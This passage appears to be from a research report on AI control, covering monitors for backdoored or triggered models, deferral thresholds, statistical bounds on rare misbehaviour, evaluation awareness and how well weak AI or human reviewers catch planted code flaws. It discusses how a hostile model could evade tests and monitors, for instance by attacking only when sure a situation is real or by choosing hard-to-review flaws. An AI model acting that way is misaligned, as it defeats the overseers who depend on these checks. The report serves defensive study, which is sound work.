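| Does badly on tests unless the prompt contains a password | 26.3 | 3.4 |
| Cheats on graded coding tasks | 22.5 | 8.6 |
| Possible political censorship (Qwen2.5) | 5.0 | −0.3 |
| Possible political censorship (DeepSeek) | 0.9 | −0.3 |

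For most of these models, the gap is far wider than the 2 standard deviations in the running example. If scores are normally distributed with the same spread in every group, a threshold that defers 1 percent of ordinary prompts would catch practically every triggered prompt for the model that gives slanted policy advice. It would also defer about nine out of ten near misses, so operators whose daily work resembles the trigger would face many false alarms. For DeepSeek, the same threshold would miss more than 90 percent of the prompts in question.

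These are extrapolations from averages. Haselhorst and colleagues mainly measured how well their scores ranked 518 groups of synthetic prompts, because they wanted to help an auditor guess the trigger from the prompts near it. Guessing this way works poorly for arbitrary strings, which have no meaningful neighbours. But an arbitrary string does raise the score when it is present (fourth row), which is enough for deferral. In a small test with one trigger, training the suspect model to suppress the signal also damaged the hidden behaviour, which then appeared on fewer than half of the prompts that should have triggered it.

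The scanner from Bullwinkel and colleagues relies on two signs that a monitor might also use. When the trigger is present, the model processes it almost separately from the rest of the prompt, and the model's output becomes much more predictable. Both signs were weaker in the models that wrote insecure code. A model producing a fixed phrase has almost no choice of words, but a model writing a flawed function still has to do most of what the user asked. The planted flaw in the coding example is therefore likely to be harder to notice than most results from fixed phrases suggest.

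Detecting a trigger does not require understanding how it produces the behaviour. In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) studied models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters in which harmless triggers cause English text to continue in French or German. They used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations into many simpler features. Some individual features separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly, yet switching them off rarely stopped the change of language. This would be a serious problem for someone trying to repair the model, but operators who hand suspicious tasks to a trusted model or person only need to detect that a trigger has fired.

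The researchers found those features by using prompts that contained the known trigger. The features' accuracy also depended on how many of the autoencoder's training examples contained a trigger. On a scale where 1 means no errors, the best feature for the French trigger at a middle layer of the larger model scored 0.95 when about 0.02 percent of the examples contained a trigger, and 1.00 when about 1 percent did. Operators looking for an unknown trigger could not add more examples of it to the training data.

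### From implanted triggers to a model that picks its moment

Like a hostile model, a model with an implanted trigger behaves well on almost every input and differently on a few, and in both cases the switch has to happen somewhere in the network. Christiano and colleagues studied triggers for this reason, as an analogy for an AI that cooperates while it detects signs of training and stops when those signs are missing. The most encouraging evidence comes from the probes that worked without any information about the trigger, since operators of a real system would also lack that information.

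The analogy is weaker in how the behaviour arises. Researchers usually implant a trigger with a short burst of extra training on a narrow set of examples. This leaves memorised examples for Microsoft's scanner to extract, and a clean earlier version of the model for weight-based methods to compare with. Hostile behaviour that developed during a model's main training might leave neither. The theorem has a similar gap, because the trigger in its game is random, while a hostile model's trigger would depend on the model's design and training. Christiano and colleagues also doubt defences that learn a normal version of the function. If learning produced the hostile behaviour, learning again from similar data could reproduce it.

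The trigger would probably differ too. A model that decides for itself when to act would be responding to a situation, such as a function that protects something valuable at a time when nobody seems to be checking, and no particular word has to be present. Hughes and colleagues say their triggers are not the most worrying kind, because the most dangerous ones would depend on the model's awareness of its situation. Their closest equivalent is a model that turns negative whenever a certain public figure is mentioned. Searching through tokens cannot reveal this unless the defender already suspects that the figure is the trigger.

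A hostile model might also consider on every task whether to attack, and nearly always decide against it. A copy trained on ordinary prompts could then learn this deliberation too, and differ from the original only in the rare decision to attack. Haselhorst and colleagues acknowledge that their method fails if the unusual computation also occurs on common inputs. They add that a score taken at the end of the prompt may miss behaviour that starts only while the model is writing, and an agent on a long task could make its decision many steps after reading the instructions.

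The two censorship models provide a test of how much this matters, because they are commercial models in which the researchers implanted nothing. They produced the weakest signals of all 12 models, and DeepSeek produced hardly any. However, two models are a small sample, and censorship of a whole topic is not a planned attack. Haselhorst and colleagues also cannot say whether anyone installed the behaviour on purpose. Still, the result fits their warning that implanted behaviours may be easier to detect than those that arise naturally.

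A moderately good internal monitor would be worth adding to a score based on the finished code, because the two detect different things. Suppose the code score defers 5 percent of honest work and misses 36 percent of attacks, while the monitor defers 1 percent of honest work and misses 44 percent of attacks. If their errors are independent, deferring whatever either one flags would miss 16 percent of attacks and defer about 6 percent of honest work. At that deferral rate, the code score alone would miss 33 percent. Operators can check the deferral rate on their own honest work, but the monitor's 44 percent miss rate comes from implanted triggers. If the monitor gave no warning of an attack the model had chosen for itself, the combined miss rate would return to about 36 percent.

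## What tests before use can say about rare behaviour

Operators who set a threshold by expected cost need to know how often the model misbehaves, and the obvious way to find out is to test it before use. A few hundred tests give a fair estimate if it misbehaves on one task in 50, but they will almost always find no misbehaviour if the rate is one in 10,000. Operators who see no misbehaviour in testing therefore have to decide how much to trust that result.

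### The rule of three

Suppose the model misbehaves on each task with probability $p$, independently of the other tasks. The chance that $n$ tests all come back clean is $(1-p)^n$. The 95 percent upper bound is the rate at which this chance is only 5 percent:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The approximation works because $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$ when $p$ is small, and $\ln 0.05$ is about $-3$. Statisticians call this the rule of three. A run of 3,000 tests with no events is therefore compatible with a rate of 1 in 1,000, which would mean 1,000 events in a million tasks.

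More confidence requires more tests. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) reports an upper bound of 5.3 errors per million runs for models that made no errors in a million runs. This is higher than the 3 per million that the rule of three would give because the paper uses a 99 percent interval.

Suppose the operators run 10,000 clean tests and then give the model 10,000 real tasks. The upper bound on the event rate is 3 in 10,000, and at that rate the chance of at least one event during the real tasks is 95 percent. The operators would need about 584,000 clean tests to lower that chance to 5 percent.

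All this assumes that the testers recognise misbehaviour when it happens. If they notice only half of it, the bound doubles to $6/n$. They might notice far fewer than half of planted flaws that pass ordinary checks.

### Replaying real conversations

Operators learn more about real use from tests whose inputs come from it. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took ChatGPT conversations with earlier models, cut each one off after a user's message and had a new model write the next reply. Another model graded the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After each release, the researchers graded real conversations in the same way and compared the rates. The study used about 1.3 million conversations.

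Most predictions were within a factor of two to five of the real rate. The worst one for GPT-5.4 was for using the browser as a calculator while presenting this as a web search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, and the real rate was 35.2. For that model, assuming that every rate would match its predecessor's was about as accurate overall as the simulation. The simulation was more useful when rates changed. When a rate changed by at least half, it predicted the direction correctly 84 percent of the time.

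OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) says the company now uses the method alongside targeted tests and red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour. The rule of three still applies, however. Williams and colleagues note that a simulation of a million conversations would probably miss a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million. The chance of seeing even one case is about 10 percent.

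### Forecasting from the riskiest inputs

The rule of three uses only whether the model misbehaved in each test. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, also measure how close it came. Language models choose their words partly at random, so a query that gets a refusal a hundred times may get a harmful answer the next time. The query's elicitation probability is the chance that the model responds to it with the behaviour in question. The method has five steps:

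1. Draw test queries from the same source as the queries the model will get in use.
2. Estimate the elicitation probability $p$ of each one.
3. Convert it to a score, $\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$, which rises with $p$.
4. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the share of test queries that score at least as high.
5. Extend the line to the score that only one query in $n$ would reach, where $n$ is the number of queries in use, and convert that score back to a probability.

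The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. For many distributions, the largest values drawn follow one of three patterns. The line is straight in one of these, the Gumbel pattern, which Jones and colleagues assume and check against data.

In an invented example, the riskiest of 1,000 test queries has an elicitation probability of 1 in 10,000, and the tenth riskiest has a probability of 1 in a million. The exponent goes from $-6$ to $-4$, so it shrinks by a third with each tenfold increase in the number of queries. The riskiest of 10,000 queries should then have a probability of about 1 in 460, and the riskiest of 100,000 about 1 in 60. Yet running the 1,000 test queries once would almost certainly have elicited none of the behaviour.

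The researchers tested the method on queries seeking information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics, with up to 100,000 queries for each. They mainly forecast the worst-query risk, the highest elicitation probability in the larger set of queries. When they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, 86 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, compared with 72 percent across all the sizes they tried. The average error across all sizes was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50, so the forecasts that missed by more than a factor of ten must often have missed by a factor of a thousand or more.

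The method underestimated the worst-query risk 34 percent of the time. A simpler baseline, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten, underestimated it 72 percent of the time. The lower rate is an improvement for safety because an underestimate gives developers false confidence.

Operators care more about the chance of at least one harmful answer when the model answers each query once:

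$$1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n} (1 - p_i)$$

This aggregate risk can be high even if no single query is very risky. Forecasts of it from 1,000 queries were off by a factor of about 20 on average, compared with more than 300 for the baseline.

In a test closer to the problem of a hostile model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere, under 100,000 sets of standing instructions. When the model never favoured the bad option in the smaller sample, the forecast of its highest probability of favouring it was off by 0.14 on average, compared with 0.18 for the baseline. This gain is small, and a model's answers to such questions may not match its behaviour on open-ended work.

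Most of these experiments also took a shortcut by measuring the model's probability of writing one particular harmful sentence, which takes a single calculation. A flaw in a program can take countless forms, so measuring its probability means having the model write the program many times. Without the shortcut, Jones and colleagues needed at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 queries.

### Estimating small probabilities with fewer samples

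Several groups have since looked for cheaper ways to measure such probabilities. One approach is importance sampling, in which researchers sample from a modified copy of the model that misbehaves more often and then correct for the modification. If the copy is 1,000 times as likely as the original to write a certain harmful answer, each appearance of that answer counts as a thousandth of an event. With $k$ answers $x_i$ from the copy, the estimate is

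$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,h(x_i)$$

where $p$ and $q$ are the answer's probabilities under the original and the copy, and $h$ is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise. The estimate is right on average if the copy can produce every harmful answer the original can. In practice, if the copy seldom produces a kind of harm that the original is prone to, most estimates will be too low.

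Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, make the copy by shifting the model's activations towards unsafe answers. Their results also show why repeated sampling is useful. When a model with 8 billion parameters answered 313 harmful queries once each, using its most likely words, it gave harmful answers to 1.6 percent of them. When it gave 10,000 random answers to each query, at least one answer was harmful for 74 percent of the queries. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, instead train the copy's weights to make the event more likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original. Their method can start without any examples of the event.

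Another approach, called splitting, reaches a rare event through a series of less rare ones. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, used it to measure how often odd, machine-generated prompts make a model write extremely long answers. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at one setting, a tenth of the prompts led to answers of at least 492 tokens. Among prompts that did so, a tenth led to at least 1,022 tokens, and among those, a tenth led to at least 2,243. About 23 percent of prompts that passed 2,243 tokens reached 6,000. Multiplying the four shares gives a probability of about 1 in 4,300 that a prompt leads to an answer of at least 6,000 tokens, estimated from 3,700 runs.

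*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to half-written answers. The method pauses the model at intervals, copies the answers that seem to be heading towards the event and drops some of the others. It weights each answer to keep the final estimate unbiased, and it doesn't need a modified model. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) adapts methods from statistical physics and computational chemistry to change answers step by step towards higher scores on some measure. But when Yang and colleagues tried this approach on events rarer than about 1 in 100,000, it never found one.

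Kim and colleagues sample inputs rather than answers. They noticed that errors on school mathematics problems cluster heavily, with 82 percent of a model's errors in one template occurring with a single fraction. Their method learns which values cause errors and tests those more often. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, sample the model's internal activations and estimate how often a given token would be the most likely next token.

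| Work | What it samples | Models | Accuracy and cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angell and colleagues | Answers from a copy with shifted activations | Five small open models | Matched plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples; about 500 for a probability near 1 in 10,000 |
| Yang and colleagues | Answers from a copy with retrained weights | 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters | Over 800 times less computing for events rarer than 1 in 10 million; on the smaller model, 95 percent of estimates typically within a factor of 16 |
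| Eshra and colleagues | Prompts, in stages | Ten open models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 200 to 3,700 runs for probabilities down to about 1 in 4,000 |
| Kim and colleagues | Mathematics problems likely to cause errors | Three small models | Up to 156 times fewer runs, but usually less than 10 times fewer |
| Parulekar and Liu | Internal activations | Models with one, two and four layers | Probabilities from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a billion; the best method depended on the penalty for underestimates |

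The most impressive figures come from the simplest events. Yang and colleagues got their 800-fold saving when estimating the probability that certain tokens appear in the text, which they could also calculate independently. Angell and colleagues measured real harmful answers, but they checked their estimates against 10,000 plain samples, which contain only about one event when the probability is 1 in 10,000. Parulekar and Liu describe their estimates as diagnostic evidence, not certification that a model is safe.

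Most of these methods also need some sign that the model is getting closer to the event. Splitting works well on an answer's length because length grows gradually. Yang and colleagues point out that an event such as an agent deleting important data either happens or does not, so a search has no partial progress to follow. They supply a separate signal to guide the search, but someone has to know what to look for. Kim and colleagues' method tests all inputs equally until it finds its first failure, so it saves no tests if the failure never appears.

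### When the test inputs differ from the real ones

Jones and colleagues assume that test queries and real queries come from the same source. Modest differences between them seem tolerable for accidental misbehaviour. Williams and colleagues calculated that if their simulation had matched the real technical environment perfectly, the change in conversations from one GPT-5 model to the next would have caused errors of at most about a factor of 2.5. Even public conversations from 2023 and 2024 gave an average error of a factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 for recent private ones.

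But small changes can matter a lot for an individual query. Angell and colleagues had another model reword harmful queries without trying to defeat any safeguards. For one query, the riskiest of 25 rewordings raised the chance of a harmful answer from about 1 in 7 million to 1 in 700. Eshra and colleagues found that generating prompts differently could change their estimates a hundredfold, and they warn against treating those estimates as rates in real use.

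A model that attacks deliberately could make its behaviour in use arbitrarily different from its behaviour in tests by attacking only in a situation that tests rarely include. Researchers can create a laboratory version of this by implanting a trigger. Suppose the situation arises on one task in 50,000 and the model then always attacks. A test of 1,000 queries drawn from the tasks the model gets in use has a 2 percent chance of including the situation. In the other 98 percent of cases, the ten highest elicitation probabilities all come from accidental misbehaviour, so extending the line through them forecasts only accidents. The line can't predict the attack because the attack's probability jumps from almost zero to one, with no slightly risky queries in between.

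More tests would eventually include that situation, but not one that arises only in use, such as when the model gets access to a system that nobody connected to the tests. Williams and colleagues say that even skewed sampling would not be enough for risks that come with new abilities or tools and that old conversations do not bring out.

### When the model recognises a test

The estimates also assume that the model behaves the same way in tests as in use. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to judge whether records of its own work came from tests or real use. It labelled 98.9 to 100 percent of records from traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.38 percent of real conversations. The clues were often obvious, such as exam-style questions.

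If a model behaves well whenever it recognises a test, the tests it recognises provide no evidence about its behaviour elsewhere. If it recognises 98.9 percent of 3,000 tests and behaves well in all of them, only 33 provide evidence, and the upper bound on its rate of bad behaviour rises from 0.1 percent to about 9 percent. A model that can recognise a test won't necessarily exploit that ability. But GPT-5.2 reasoned explicitly about being in a test in 1.2 to 26.8 percent of cases in the tests for deceptive behaviour and cheating, compared with 0.018 percent in real conversations.

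Models recognise replayed conversations as tests much less often. Recognition rates in the simulation were at most 2.6 times those in real use, so GPT-5.2 would have labelled at most about 14 percent of simulated conversations as tests. Discarding that share would barely change the bound. Agents that use software tools are harder to simulate because the simulator must also produce realistic tool responses. When the simulator had the original code and records of past tool responses, a judge model asked to pick the real record from a pair chose the simulated one 49.5 percent of the time, about the same as guessing.

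A cautious attacker could still defeat a realistic simulation by attacking only when it has strong evidence that the situation is real. It would not need to identify the tests, because it would behave well whenever it was unsure. It would then pass every test that left any doubt, but would also miss many real opportunities to attack. More efficient sampling does not help, because if the model never attacks on a test input, a perfect estimate of its attack rate on that input is zero.

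### What the estimates offer someone setting a threshold

For accidental misbehaviour, these methods supply the rate that the cost rule needs. The rule suits accidents because changing the threshold does not change how often they happen. An error in the rate matters, but not in proportion to its size. In the running example, suppose accidents have the same distribution of scores as attacks and the best threshold is 1, which defers 16 percent of the work and misses 16 percent of the bad cases. If the operators underestimate the rate by a factor of five, they set the threshold at 1.8, defer 3.6 percent of the work and miss 42 percent of the bad cases. If they underestimate it by a factor of 21, the size of the error in the worst GPT-5.4 prediction, they defer 0.6 percent and miss 70 percent.

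Developers can correct such an error later, since accidents recur and records of the model in use will show their real rate. The tests may also turn up examples of misbehaviour for training the scoring program.

Operators could define the rare event as misbehaviour that also scores below the threshold. The estimate would then be the rate at which bad work gets through, which is what they most want to know. Liu and colleagues show that their method can reuse samples when the definition of the event changes, so one set might serve for several thresholds. Someone would still need a way to recognise misbehaviour without relying on the suspicion score.

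None of this gives an attack rate for a model that chooses when to attack. Operators still need the worst-case threshold for such a model, and they can set it from the miss rate alone.

The rule of three also applies to the miss rate. If testers write 50 artificial attacks and all of them score above the threshold, the miss rate could still be as high as 6 percent. Showing that it is below 1 percent would take about 300 attacks without a miss.

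## Experiments with weaker models as reviewers

The running example assumed that a trusted reviewer of deferred work approves 30 percent of the attacks it sees. Experiments suggest that a weak AI reviewer could approve far more, but nearly all of those experiments used flaws that nobody had planted.

### Ratings for overseers and the models they oversee

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied how well weaker models oversee stronger ones. They used Elo ratings, a system from chess that converts the difference between two players' ratings into a chance of winning. If the overseer has rating $E_G$ and its opponent has rating $E_H$, the overseer wins with probability

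$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_H - E_G)/400}}$$

Equal ratings give the overseer a 50 percent chance, and a 400-point disadvantage gives it about 9 percent.

The researchers had 14 models play four games against each other. In each game, every model got one rating as overseer and another as opponent. The researchers compared these ratings with the models' general ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two chatbots' answers. They fitted lines to the results to measure how quickly skill on each side of a game grows with general ability, and to estimate how often oversight would succeed against an opponent whose general rating was 400 points higher.

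| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which of two arguing models is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Work out, with four other players, who is secretly eliminating them | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Notice a flaw planted in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping from a simulated company | 9.4% |

These estimates allow for intermediate steps. A weak trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next, and every step has to succeed. The figures use the best number of steps, so a weak model that reviewed the strongest one directly would do no better. They are also extrapolations, because the models' general ratings spanned only 274 points, from 1103 to 1377.

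Debate looks much safer than the other games, but a judge who picked a side at random would be right half the time. More importantly, greater ability helped judges but not debaters in Debate. In Backdoor Code, it helped writers a lot and overseers only slightly, so the overseer falls behind as both sides improve.

Backdoor Code is the closest of the four games to the coding example. The writer altered solutions to competition-level programming problems. An alteration counted only if the program still passed its ordinary tests but gave a wrong answer on an input the writer had chosen. The overseer judged the program five times, and the majority verdict decided the game.

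The details of this game are more encouraging than the 10 percent estimate. Even the strongest writers won no more than about half their games against the weakest overseers. Stronger writers won more often because they produced working flaws more often, but those flaws were no harder to spot than weaker writers' flaws. The overseer also won whenever the writer failed to produce a working flaw, so its win rate overstates how often it noticed working flaws. Engels and colleagues add that the flaws were often obvious to people, since they only had to pass automated tests.

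### How often AI reviewers find flaws in code

Most research on AI code review uses accidental flaws. *Broken by Default* (Blain and Noiseux, 2026) used a formal solver to prove that certain AI-written programs had security flaws, then asked each model to review its own programs. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,000 changes to 98 open-source projects, each containing a bug that developers had identified and fixed. Developers found half of these bugs before merging the change into the shared code and half afterwards. A reviewer got credit if the bug was among its five most serious findings.

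Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *CR-Bench-v2*, traced known defects back to the changes that introduced them. *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (2026) counts a problem as found if a separate coding model can fix it by following the reviewer's comments. Amro and Alalfi (2025), in *GitHub's Copilot Code Review*, ran the only test in this group with deliberate flaws. They submitted seven collections of deliberately vulnerable code to an early version of GitHub's AI reviewer.

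| Study | Flaws | Reviewer | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blain and Noiseux | Accidental, in 89 programs | The model that wrote each program | 79% |
| Yang and colleagues | Accidental, 500 found before merging | Claude Opus 5 | 79.6% |
| | | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 43.0% |
| Yang and colleagues | Accidental, 500 found after merging | Claude Opus 5 | 64.2% |
| | | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 23.0% |
| Pereira and colleagues | Accidental, in 174 changes | GPT-5.2, checking its own review | 33.0% |
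| | | Gemini Code Assist | 8.1% |
| *Code Review Agent Benchmark* | Accidental, in ordinary code changes | Tools including Claude Code and Codex | About 40% |
| Amro and Alalfi | Deliberate, for teaching and testing | Copilot code review, 2025 preview | Almost none |

The models in Blain and Noiseux's test recognised 70 of 89 flawed programs. With a sample this small, the true miss rate could plausibly be from 14 to 31 percent. GPT-4o did worst, recognising 12 of its 18 programs, and Mistral Large did best, recognising all 17 of its programs. Six conventional scanning tools together had missed almost all flaws of this kind. But the models' task was easy, because the researchers asked specifically about security and the flaws were of well-known types.

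Changes to real software are harder to review. Bugs found only after merging may be the better guide to planted flaws, because they had already escaped one review. They also explain much of the disagreement between the benchmarks. The defects in Pereira and colleagues' test had all escaped review too, and the best reviewers found a third of them. Claude Opus 4.6, a model from early 2026, scored a similar 36.4 percent on the bugs found after merging in Yang and colleagues' test.

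Operators would probably have to choose a trusted model closer to Haiku than to Opus. Haiku 4.5 found 33 percent of the bugs across both kinds, and Opus 5 found 71.9 percent. The best result among frontier models rose from 47.7 to 71.9 percent between February and July 2026. Trusted models benefit from this progress only after a delay, and only if operators come to trust more capable models.

In Pereira and colleagues' test, GPT-5-mini found as many defects as the larger GPT-5.2, although a smaller share of its comments were useful. All four models they tested did better, by 3 to 13 percentage points, when they criticised and revised their own reviews.

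Reviewers do worse when they need to know more about the project. Yang and colleagues found that bugs visible in the changed lines were much easier to catch than bugs that required knowledge of other files or of how the program behaves when it runs. Performance dropped by up to 25.5 percent on two large proprietary code collections, where fewer bugs were visible in the changed lines. A trusted model that receives only the suspicious function would have the same difficulty.

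Copilot had the worst result in the table. It reviewed 1,011 files of one training application and made one comment, about a spelling mistake. This was a preview version from early 2025, so the result is weak evidence about current models. The flaws were deliberate, but the people who wrote them wanted to teach programmers or test scanning tools and had no reason to hide them from a reviewer.

*A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, 2025) reports that OpenAI's AI reviewer checks every proposed change to the company's internal code and that over 80 percent of developers' reactions are positive. Developers can't react to flaws the reviewer missed, though, so this figure doesn't measure how many flaws it catches. The same model also writes code and reviews it, which is a reasonable way to catch accidental flaws, but a hostile model could approve its own attacks.

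### False alarms

Detection rates mean little without false alarm rates, because a reviewer that rejected everything would catch every attack. Every change in Yang and colleagues' test contained a bug, so the test can't show how reviewers treat changes without bugs. Opus 5 made about six comments per change, and someone would still have to decide which ones justified rejecting it. A reviewer whose comments are mostly useful can also miss most defects. Pereira and colleagues rated 78 percent of Gemini Code Assist's comments as useful, but it found only 8.1 percent of the known defects.

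Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, measured both missed flaws and false alarms by giving models the flawed and the repaired version of the same function. The flaws were accidental. One DeepSeek model found 45 percent of the flawed versions and wrongly flagged about 27 percent of the repaired ones. With its reasoning mode switched on, it found 78 percent but wrongly flagged about 60 percent, so it flagged more code without getting much better at telling the two versions apart.

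If this model's judgements followed the same kind of distribution as the scores in the running example, both pairs of rates would correspond to a gap of about half a standard deviation, compared with 2 in the example. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the model, because a repaired function may differ from the flawed one by a single line, while most honest work doesn't closely resemble an attack.

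Developers can adjust how suspicious a reviewer is. In 2024, OpenAI introduced CriticGPT, a model that criticises code written by ChatGPT, and tested it on naturally occurring bugs and on bugs that people had inserted. The company could make CriticGPT search harder for problems, so that it missed fewer bugs but invented more. Operators therefore have to choose a threshold for the reviewer as well as one for deferral.

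### Confirmation bias and misplaced trust

Confirmation bias is the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. In the running example, only about one deferred task in 780 is an attack, so a reviewer has good reason to believe that any given task is not an attack. That belief could also bias how the reviewer reads a task that is an attack.

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested people who knew that an AI system was usually but not always right. Each of 192 participants answered four difficult questions, talked to the AI about them and could then change their answers. Their accuracy rose from 55 to 71 percent, but they would have done better by accepting all the AI's answers, 75 percent of which were right. They also moved towards the AI's answer when it was wrong, though less than when it was right.

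Half the participants first read arguments that the AI had written for both possible answers. This did not significantly improve their overall accuracy, but they did better on the questions the AI had got wrong. That benefit matters more than the overall result to operators worried about attacks, because safety depends on how reviewers handle bad work. But the evidence for it is weaker, because it comes from an unplanned analysis. Offering a bonus made no measurable difference. In a second study, participants who researched the AI's answers online became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong.

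The description that accompanies code can also sway AI reviewers. In *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026) gave eight models identical code with different descriptions of the author, the task or an earlier verdict. The wording of the task had the largest effect. When it stressed the benefits of correctly identifying safe code, the share of accidental flaws the models found was on average 25 percentage points lower than with neutral wording. More alarming wording generally led to more detections, but false alarms rose about as much. Across the different descriptions of the author, about half of the functions the models flagged were flawed, which is roughly what flagging at random would achieve, since half of all the functions were flawed.

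False reassurance does more harm than false warnings. Liu and Gao attached true or false notes to each function and told the models that the notes came from an analysis tool. False notes saying that a safety check was present lowered detection by up to 19 percentage points compared with true notes about the same code. False notes saying that a check was missing never significantly lowered accuracy, because the models tended to look for the check and find it. An untrusted model's comments on its own code are reassurance of this kind, so operators have reason to remove them before review, as Engels and colleagues did in Backdoor Code.

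Telling the models to be sceptical did not reliably help. A better method was to check each note against the code in a separate step and then show the reviewer which notes were false. For one model, this raised accuracy despite false reassurance by 12 percentage points on 300 new pairs of functions. The gain for a second model was half as large and could have been due to chance.

Instructions can work when they specify what to check. Xu (2026), in *The Oversight Gap*, asked nine models to notice when an assistant had given a customer another customer's data. Some of these leaks are invisible in a single conversation, because another person's address looks just like the customer's own. If $P_0$ and $P_1$ are the distributions of clean and leaking conversations, and $\text{TV}$ is the statistical distance between them, no reviewer who sees one conversation can do better than

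$$\text{balanced accuracy} \le \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{TV}(P_0, P_1)$$

Balanced accuracy averages the share of leaks blocked and the share of clean conversations approved, so guessing scores 50 percent. In the easiest version of the test, the leaked value was plainly of the wrong type, such as a blood group in place of an address. A 20-line program scored 100 percent, but the models averaged 60.9 percent, and Xu detected no link between their general ability and their scores. Telling the models to check the value's type closed 61 percent of the shortfall.

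To judge the invisible leaks, the models needed a second run to compare with the original conversation. Xu ran the request again with different data for the other customers and gave the models both results and a rule for comparing them. They were then right 90 percent of the time, compared with 50.4 percent when they had to imagine the second run. Redoing a suspicious task has this advantage because it gives the trusted party a second version to compare with the original.

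Another proposal is to have strong models help the weak reviewer. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had two models with different answers look for the exact point where they disagreed and change their answers if persuaded. After reading these discussions, weaker judges chose the right answer 62.1 percent of the time, compared with 49.2 percent after a standard debate. The method assumes that both models are honestly seeking the truth, so the result doesn't apply to a hostile one.

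### What a measured miss rate does to safety

The escape formula, $m + (1-m)e$, shows how much these rates matter. In the running example, 36 percent of attacks score below the threshold at 5 percent deferral. The table's figures depend on the assumptions that reviewers miss attacks as often as they missed accidental flaws and that operators reject the work whenever the reviewer finds the flaw.

| What happens to deferred work | Deferred attacks approved | Attacks that succeed |
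|---|---|---|
| The trusted party redoes it | 0% | 36% |
| Review at the rate in Blain and Noiseux's test | 21% | 50% |
| Review at the rate of Claude Opus 5 | 28% | 54% |
| Review at the rate of Claude Haiku 4.5 | 67% | 79% |

With a reviewer like Haiku 4.5, deferral would stop only about one attack in five. Even if Haiku reviewed every task, 67 percent of attacks would succeed.

The earlier comparison between review and redoing also changes. On the same assumptions, review at Haiku's miss rate would have a total expected loss of about 3,040 tasks per run, compared with 1,270 for redoing. Review would be the better choice only if the reviewer approved fewer than about 19 percent of attacks, and none of the three rates in the table is that low. False alarms lower that threshold further, because a reviewer that rejected 60 percent of honest work would send most of it to be redone anyway.

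The true rate for planted flaws could be lower or higher than these figures. Deferred attacks have already scored as suspicious, so they may be easier to recognise than an average bug, and the reviewer knows which piece of work to examine closely. But unlike a programmer who makes a mistake, a hostile model can choose the task and the kind of flaw. It could favour flaws that depend on distant parts of the project, which AI reviewers already find hardest.

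## Experiments with people who look for rare problems

The reviewer of deferred work may also be a person. In the running example, that person would read roughly 500 flagged functions per run and find an attack in at most one of them. Psychologists have studied this kind of work for two decades, mostly with pictures. They have found that people miss a larger share of what they are looking for when it is rare, which they call the low-prevalence effect.

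### The same search with fewer targets

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, asked people to look for tools in cluttered displays of overlapping, semi-transparent photographs. People missed 7 percent of the tools when half the displays contained one, and 30 percent when 1 percent of the displays did.

Older experiments on vigilance had already shown that people overlook rare signals. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that the signals in those experiments appeared only briefly. But an X-ray of a suitcase or a piece of code stays on the screen until the person checking it moves on, so anyone who misses a target could have kept looking.

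A prevalence of 1 percent is still high compared with deferral, where about one flagged task in 780 is an attack. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes data from a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. Players found 92 percent of the items that appeared more than 1 percent of the time, but only 27 percent of the items from the 30 kinds that appeared less than 0.15 percent of the time. This comparison is less controlled than the laboratory one, because the rare items were different objects from the common ones and may have been harder to recognise.

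### Ability and readiness

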